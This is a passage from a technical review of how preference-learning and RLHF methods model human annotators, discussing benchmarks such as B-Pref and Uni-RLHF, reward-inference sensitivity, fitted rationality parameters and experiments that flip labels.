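The models above come from studies of how people act. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) instead uses human labels on pairs of segments. The standard partial-return model gives every moment equal weight, whereas the paper's neural network learns how much each moment counts and lets the reward at one moment depend on what happened before. The idea is that an annotator may judge a whole clip by one dramatic stumble.

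A simulated four-legged robot was trained to cross mazes using rewards learned from the human labels. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the robot averaged 49 across four maze datasets with the new model and 20 with the standard one. It scored 59 with the true reward.

A larger study, *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), did not find the same advantage. It collected labels from about 100 crowd workers on many tasks, including the same four maze datasets. With the same learning algorithm, the standard model averaged 51.7 on these mazes and a version of the new one averaged 51.1, though the new model did raise average scores with two other learning algorithms. These scores are only indirect evidence about annotators, because a network can produce a better robot by giving rewards that are easier to learn from, without describing more accurately how people judge clips.

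### Personal, contextual and dynamic models

Lindner and El-Assady argue that a model of human feedback has to be personal, because a novice may be able to judge a task but not demonstrate it. It also has to be contextual, because a doctor may assess an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and dynamic, because people learn, tire and lose interest as they work. The policy model adapts to one person but assumes that the person's policy stays the same throughout.

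Their paper is a call for research that lists 18 open questions and offers no model to test. The evidence supports some of its recommendations better than others. About half of the participants in the longer kidney study gave answers that drifted between sessions, and the wording of a question changed what players of the delivery game compared. But which doctor graded a case explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts. A developer who added a parameter for every possible influence would use most of the labels to estimate effects that hardly matter.

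### B-Pref's scripted teachers

Researchers often want to compare learning algorithms on thousands of labels, which would be slow and expensive to collect from people. They usually replace the annotator with a scripted teacher, a program that knows the true reward and labels pairs accordingly. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made these teachers less perfect. Their benchmark changes one thing about the perfect teacher at a time:

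| Teacher | How it labels a pair of segments |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers at random |
| Skip | Discards the pair if neither segment earns enough |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Cuts a reward's weight by 10% for each step before the end |

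Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms performed fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the harder walking task, labels from the Skip teacher, which skips some pairs, or the Equal teacher, which declares ties, were more useful than the Oracle's perfect labels.

The benchmark shows that algorithms which work with perfect labels can be fragile, but not how fragile they would be with people. As Lindner and El-Assady point out, its teachers aren't based on human data or on research into cognitive biases. Reversing 10% of answers is equivalent to a lapse rate of 20%, which is twice the rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 and ten times the maximum that the first kidney study allows on its easy pairs.

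The Myopic teacher is the only one with a consistent bias, and it may be the wrong one. It gives more weight to recent rewards, so a reward ten steps before the end of a segment counts for about a third as much as one at the end. But in the delivery game, people also considered what would happen after the segment. The Myopic teacher doesn't, so it would not mark down a segment for ending with a car about to hit a wall. The benchmark also has no teacher that simulates fatigue, a bias towards the first option or preferences that differ from the other teachers'.

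### Scripted labels against human labels

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made an early comparison of human and scripted labels. They trained agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games, with labels either from contractors, who watched clips of one or two seconds, or from a script that always chose the clip with more reward. On some tasks, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because people rewarded useful steps towards the goal.

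Annotators can also do harm when they try to guide the agent by rewarding intermediate steps. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which combined labels with recorded human play, found that human and scripted labels worked about equally well in most games. Human labels were better only in Beamrider. They were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, mainly because annotators had rewarded intermediate steps and the learned reward then encouraged the wrong behaviour.

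Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison with their crowd workers. The table gives average results for agents trained on each kind of reward:

| Task | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Qbert, score | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |
| Pong, score | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Boxing, score | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Enduro, score | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |
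| Driving, success rate over three scenarios | 70% | 63% | 71% |
| Simulated walking and running, score over nine datasets | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |

They conclude that crowd labels consistently beat scripted ones in the Atari games. Crowd labels did come out ahead in all five, but in Pong, Boxing and Enduro the difference is well within the variation between only three training runs. The Breakout result is more striking because scripted labels did better there in 2018. Whether people or scripts make better teachers apparently depends on the instructions, the annotators and the learning algorithm as well as the game.

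Yuan and colleagues suggest that scripted labels are short-sighted, since a script counts only the reward inside each clip. If neither clip contains a point, the script labels them a tie, while a person may see that one player is about to miss the ball. This agrees with the evidence that people compare clips by something closer to regret than to partial return.

However, their crowd workers were not typical. The researchers showed each worker five examples with explanations, then discarded labels from anyone who did badly on a set of pairs with expert answers. On one driving task, these measures brought agreement with expert labels to 98%. Removing people who disagree with experts raises agreement, so this figure is weak evidence about crowd workers in general.

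Having people and a script label the same pairs would be more informative. Yuan and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues did this with small batches of expert labels and found high rates of disagreement. But disagreement on labels need not change the trained agent much. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) compared results from both kinds of label for three learning methods. One method did significantly worse with scripted labels and the other two did about the same, so an algorithm's ranking on scripted labels may not hold on human labels.

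*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists three ways in which realistic human labels differ from its scripted ones. People give less direct feedback, label fewer examples, and produce noisier labels. All three make human labels less informative, and a script can imitate them by hiding information or adding errors. The results from Breakout and the driving scenarios suggest that adding noise cannot reproduce every difference, because people can also supply information that the scripted reward leaves out.

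### Can behaviour separate values from errors?

Richer models also face a problem that more data on people's choices can't solve. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann set it out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward, which is what the person values, combined with a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, which many combinations of reward and planner could produce.

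An annotator who always picks the longer answer might value length and choose perfectly, hate length and always choose the answer they like least, or value nothing and click on the longer answer from habit. All three explanations predict every click equally well. The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity, because reversing the signs of β and of every utility leaves each probability unchanged.

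Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help separate their values from their biases, because it may favour an absurd explanation over the true one. An observer who can describe the behaviour needs only a few more words to add that the person values doing exactly that. The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's real values and biases separately.

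The ambiguity matters in practice when a developer adds a bias to the model. Suppose that annotators' log odds of choosing answer i over answer j are

β(U(i) − U(j)) + b(L(i) − L(j)),

where L is an answer's length and b measures a bias towards length. Adding c to the utility of each word and subtracting βc from b changes none of the model's predictions. No quantity of labels can then show how much of the effect is bias and how much is taste, unless the developer assumes that length has no value of its own.

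Showing annotators the same pair of answers in both orders reveals a bias towards the first answer, because almost everyone would accept that an answer isn't worth more for appearing first. An extra parameter for an error is worth adding to the teacher model if the researcher can vary the cause of that error while the utilities stay fixed.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour isn't enough to infer people's preferences without assumptions. The best reply is that modest assumptions can recover a good deal. Requiring β to be positive, so that people choose what they prefer more often than not, rules out an annotator who always picks the worst answer. Bobu and colleagues could test two models without knowing people's rewards by assuming that the paths on the right were all equally good and that adding more of them didn't change how much people liked left compared with right. In the delivery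 game, the researchers set the rewards themselves, so they could measure how players turned rewards into choices.

Applying a pattern of errors from a task with known rewards to one where the values are unknown is harder to justify. People who allow too little for a bad starting position in a driving game may not make the same mistake when they judge a long conversation, and their choices in the new task can't show whether they do. According to Lindner and El-Assady, attempts to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results.

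A developer could also ask annotators directly. For example, an annotator who picked a long answer could see both answers again with the padding removed and say whether they stand by their choice. If they change their mind, the developer still has to decide that the second choice shows what they value and the first was a mistake.

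## How much does a poor fit damage the learned reward?

A wrong model of annotators can still produce a usable reward. As Sun and colleagues argue, picking the best of several answers only requires ranking them correctly, although a HUB agent also needs the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. So an error that multiplies every utility by the same factor does little harm, but one that changes their order can be serious.

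### Rescaling and reordering

Suppose every annotator has β = 2 but the learner assumes β = 1. When two answers have a gap of 1, annotators pick the better one 88% of the time, and the learner infers a gap of 2. It doubles all the other gaps too. In the conference example, the learner would value the three kinds of paper at 16, 10 and 2 instead of 8, 5 and 1. ICLR would average 13.2 and ICML 11.2, so the system would still recommend ICLR.

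The scale of the reward does matter when the reward is weighed against something else. A HUB agent weighs rewards against the amount deducted for asking a question. In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty when the chatbot moves away from its original behaviour, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving that penalty.

Using one β for annotators who differ can change the order. Suppose that answer A is better than B by 1, and C is better than B by 2. A reliable teacher compares A with B, and a noisy one compares C with B:

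| Pair | True gap | Teacher's β | Picks the better answer | Gap inferred with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 |
| C and B | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |

The learner ranks A above C, although C is the best answer, and more labels only make it more confident in that ranking. Held-out labels on the same two pairs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the fitted model predicts both percentages exactly.

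The mistake comes from how the developer divided the labelling between the teachers. If each teacher labelled half the comparisons of each pair, A would beat B 75% of the time and C would beat B 86% of the time. The inferred gaps would be 1.1 and 1.8, which correctly puts C above A. Comparing A with C directly would also help. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* shows that when no Bradley-Terry model fits, each pair influences the result in proportion to how often annotators compared it. C's learned reward would equal A's once the A–C pair had about a fifth as many labels as each other pair if the reliable teacher labelled it, or about three fifths as many if the noisy teacher did.

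Daniels-Koch and Freedman note that standard algorithms treat all feedback alike. A developer could therefore run into this problem without noticing. For example, if experts label the pairs that differ in accuracy and crowd workers label the pairs that differ in friendliness, the learned reward will give accuracy too much weight.

### Can a small error in the model cause a large error in the reward?

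Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much a wrong model of a person can distort the inferred reward. They looked at demonstrations, where a person performs a task and the learner infers the person's goal. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

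Their worst-case result applies when actions can vary continuously. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the reward parameter determines whether high or low numbers are better. The person's reward favours low numbers, but people with that reward wildly overvalue a tiny range around 1. The learner sees the person choose 1 and wrongly infers that high numbers are better. The assumed model is almost perfect on average because the range is so narrow, but the only observation falls inside it. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to coincide exactly with the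 observed actions.

They also prove a reassuring result. On average over datasets,

squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × divergence,

where c measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour falls as the reward parameters move away from their best values. The bound requires "strong log-concavity", which roughly means that an action can't go out of favour as a reward rises and then come back into favour. This holds for many choices, but not all. In one of their counterexamples, going up is the best move on a small grid when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

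The bound is weak for preference labels when utility gaps can be large. For a single pair under the logistic rule with β = 1, 2/c is about 10 if gaps never exceed 1, but about 300 if they can reach 5. The logistic curve is so flat at wide gaps that a small error in the choice rate becomes a large error in utility. For example, with a 10% lapse rate and a true gap of 5, the divergence is only 0.07, but a learner that ignores lapses infers a gap of 2.8.

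For a test with human data, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the learner models ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

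The last model was bound to do well because it was an exact copy of the program whose behaviour the learner was interpreting. More usefully, accuracy improved steadily across the models leading up to it, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large loss of accuracy. But the test covered only one game with one unknown number, and the players were taking actions rather than comparing options.

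### Systematic biases

Larger errors can do more damage. In *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), simulated people had biases such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism. A learner that treated them as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

One simulated person heads for a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. The learner models them as having considered both, so it infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the bigger one. Every further demonstration from the same starting point reinforces this error.

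The learner often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. A bias can even help if the learner models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned far ahead behaved much the same whatever their reward was, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. Short-sighted drivers behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, and a learner that knew how far ahead they planned could recover about half of the missing information. The argument for noisy teachers is similar, because their errors also depend on what they value.

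In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) considered a different mistake, that of assuming people are deliberately teaching when they are simply doing the task. Suppose a robot has to learn whether it may walk on grass, and it sees a person walk along the pavement. This is weak evidence that grass is forbidden if the person is just going somewhere, because they might have taken the pavement anyway. But it is strong evidence if they are teaching, because a teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed.

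Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly modelling a person as a teacher is riskier than wrongly modelling them as someone just doing the task. The literal robot, which is designed for a person just doing the task, is by definition the best robot for that person. It does at least as well if the person teaches instead. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a robot designed for a teacher does with someone who isn't teaching.

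The test data came from 60 Mechanical Turk workers, who crossed a grid where tiles of three colours could each be safe or dangerous. Some workers earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would watch them, and they also earned the learner's points. As predicted, wrongly assuming that workers were teaching was a worse mistake than wrongly assuming that they were not. The literal robot, which assumes that workers are not teaching, was slightly more accurate even with the workers who were trying to teach, but the difference was not significant.

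One reason may be that people differ. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the workers in the teaching group. In simulations, this mixture of workers lowered the teaching-minded robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. The teaching-minded robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so the mixture explains only part of the result.

The paper also shows, with a constructed example, that a model which predicts people's behaviour better can be worse at inferring their reward. The example depends partly on luck, since the less accurate model's error happens to offset the learner's wrong belief about how common each reward is. With real people, a mixture of the two models predicted the teaching group's behaviour far better than either model alone, but using it did not make the inferred rewards more accurate. A developer who chooses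 the teacher model with the lowest held-out loss therefore can't assume that it will infer the reward most accurately.

### Does fitting β help?

Measuring β is the obvious remedy if a wrong value causes errors. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) asked people to act on a reward the researchers supplied, and chose the β that best explained the answers. They then used that β to infer unknown rewards from the same people.

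In simulations, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. The usual default, β = 1, did badly when the simulated person was very noisy. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose an annotator picks the worse of two answers whose true rewards differ by 1. If the learner assumes β = 1, this mistake has a 27% probability under the true reward, which therefore remains plausible. If the learner assumes β = 5, the probability is 0.7%, so a single mistake makes the true reward look very unlikely.

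A single wrong β only rescales utilities if the learner is free to stretch or shrink them and has enough labels to estimate them. The learner in these simulations had five answers and a fixed list of 1,000 possible rewards, so it couldn't always compensate for a wrong β by choosing smaller gaps. The HUB agent also considers a limited list of utilities, so an inflated β is risky there too.

Fitting β also helped with some simulated biases, including short-sightedness, but the learner usually still did much worse than one that knew the bias. Fitting β did not help with excessive optimism. An optimist's errors follow a pattern that no single β can reproduce when the optimism is strong.

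In the test on real people, seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested the learner on the fifth. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by giving the game slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered them almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because choosing well required an accurate estimate of how reliable each kind was.

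Results from seven people answering easy questions can't show how much fitting β would help with chatbot labels. But it still makes sense that fitting matters most when a learner combines sources with different noise levels, as it did with answers A, B and C.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives every label its own β. They used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, each with an unbiased answer and a biased one, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They then used a language model to estimate how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and gave labels that probably did a β close to zero.

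| Training | Unbiased answers on test questions |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Any fixed β | About 1.7% |
| A separate β for each label | 67.6% |

Every fixed β failed because, if 75% of labels favour the biased answer, that answer gets the higher score under any positive β. The separate values worked because the judge supplied information missing from the labels. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

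The method therefore filters labels with a second opinion more than it measures how rational annotators are. It suits questions with a right answer. When two answers differ in tone, a judge that marks the annotator's preference as biased may only be replacing it with the judge's own preference. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Another way to measure the damage is to corrupt real labels and retrain. After the choice-blindness experiment described earlier, Wu randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF and trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the result.

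The main measure was the reward margin, which is how far a reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, averaged over test pairs. It halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller network and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy on the test labels fell much more slowly. These are the losses for the smaller network:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
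|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Wu takes this as a warning that developers who watch only accuracy will miss serious damage. However, much of the lost margin is harmless rescaling, since the better answer still wins most comparisons as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed at random. Reversing a share s of the labels this way is equivalent to a lapse rate of 2s. Under the logistic rule, this should halve the inferred gap when s is about 25% for close pairs and about 15% for pairs with a gap of 3. The smaller network's result falls within that range, and the larger network did better.

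Reversing 10% of the labels also changed the reward model's ranking of 11% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, the original model must have matched the human label on only about 54% of those pairs. Most of them were probably close calls, and two networks trained on identical labels would also rank some of these differently.

To see how the margin affects a chatbot's answers, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Judged by the reward model trained on the original labels, the picks got worse as corruption rose, and at 50% they were no better than random. The test therefore measured departure from that model, not from what people want. Every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This happens with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest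 of four, so it doesn't show that the answers improved.

Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many were wrong. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the widest reward margins or on those with the narrowest. Reversing the widest-margin pairs left most of the signal intact, while reversing the narrowest-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. In the smaller network, 23% of verdicts changed in the first case and 40% in the second.

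This is worrying, because people make most of their mistakes on close pairs. It is also odd, since a reversed label on a clear pair is the larger error under the hidden-utility model. Reversing all the labels on clear pairs should teach the network the opposite of people's strongest preferences. Perhaps the margins did not reliably show which pairs the annotators had found close. A repeat of the experiment could select pairs by how often annotators disagreed about them.

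Artificial flips also differ from human errors. A person who can't tell two answers apart chooses at random and gets about half of such pairs right, whereas the targeted experiment reversed every label on the closest pairs. Random flips are not concentrated enough on close pairs, because they are just as likely when one answer is good and the other is terrible. They are also unrelated to length, tone or any other feature, so they can't reproduce a mistake that all annotators make.

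The flips were added to data that already contained errors. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the original labels were wrong. The earlier conversion from agreement rates suggests about 25%, in which case between a third and two fifths of all labels were wrong when the margin halved.

### When more labels help

On the optimistic view, random errors make labelling more expensive but do no lasting harm to the learned reward. If annotators pick the better answer more than half the time on every pair, and each pair gets a similar mixture of annotators, enough labels will reveal the right order. For close pairs, reversing a share s of labels multiplies the number needed by about 1/(1 − 2s)², or 1.6 at 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 6 at 30%.

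Some of the misfits found in people are of this kind, and others are not:

| Misfit | Will more labels give the right order? |
|---|---|
| Changed answers on close pairs | Yes |
| Lapses | Yes, but wide gaps will look too narrow |
| Favouring the first answer | Yes, if the form randomises the order |
| Some annotators noisier than others | Yes, if each pair gets a similar mixture of annotators |
| Some qualities harder for everyone to judge | Not reliably |
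| Judging where a segment leads, when the learner counts only the reward inside it | No |
| Similar answers splitting the vote in a list | No, but comparing pairs avoids it |
| Errors that nearly all annotators share | No |
| Crowd workers who want something different from experts | No, if the aim is to learn what experts want |

Qualities that are hard to judge cause the same problem as answers A, B and C, even when all annotators have the same skills. The two clinicians who rated a medical advice tool agreed far more often on jargon than on diagnostic accuracy. If comparisons follow the same pattern, a learner with a single β will give jargon too much weight and accuracy too little. Collecting pairs in which one answer is clearer and the other more accurate would help, because annotators then have to weigh the two qualities against each other.

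Errors that all annotators share are the hardest to find. *BA-DPO* (2026) models each annotator as biased towards certain kinds of answer and proves that, if the annotators' labels overlap enough, the differences between their biases can be estimated. The average bias can't be estimated, for the same reason that labels alone can't separate a shared bias towards length from a taste for it. If some of Bai and colleagues' workers had checked links and others had not, a model could have detected the difference in their labels. If nobody checked, the labels would look the same as those of people who like broken links. A developer would need other evidence, for example from paying a few annotators to open every link and comparing their choices with everyone else's.
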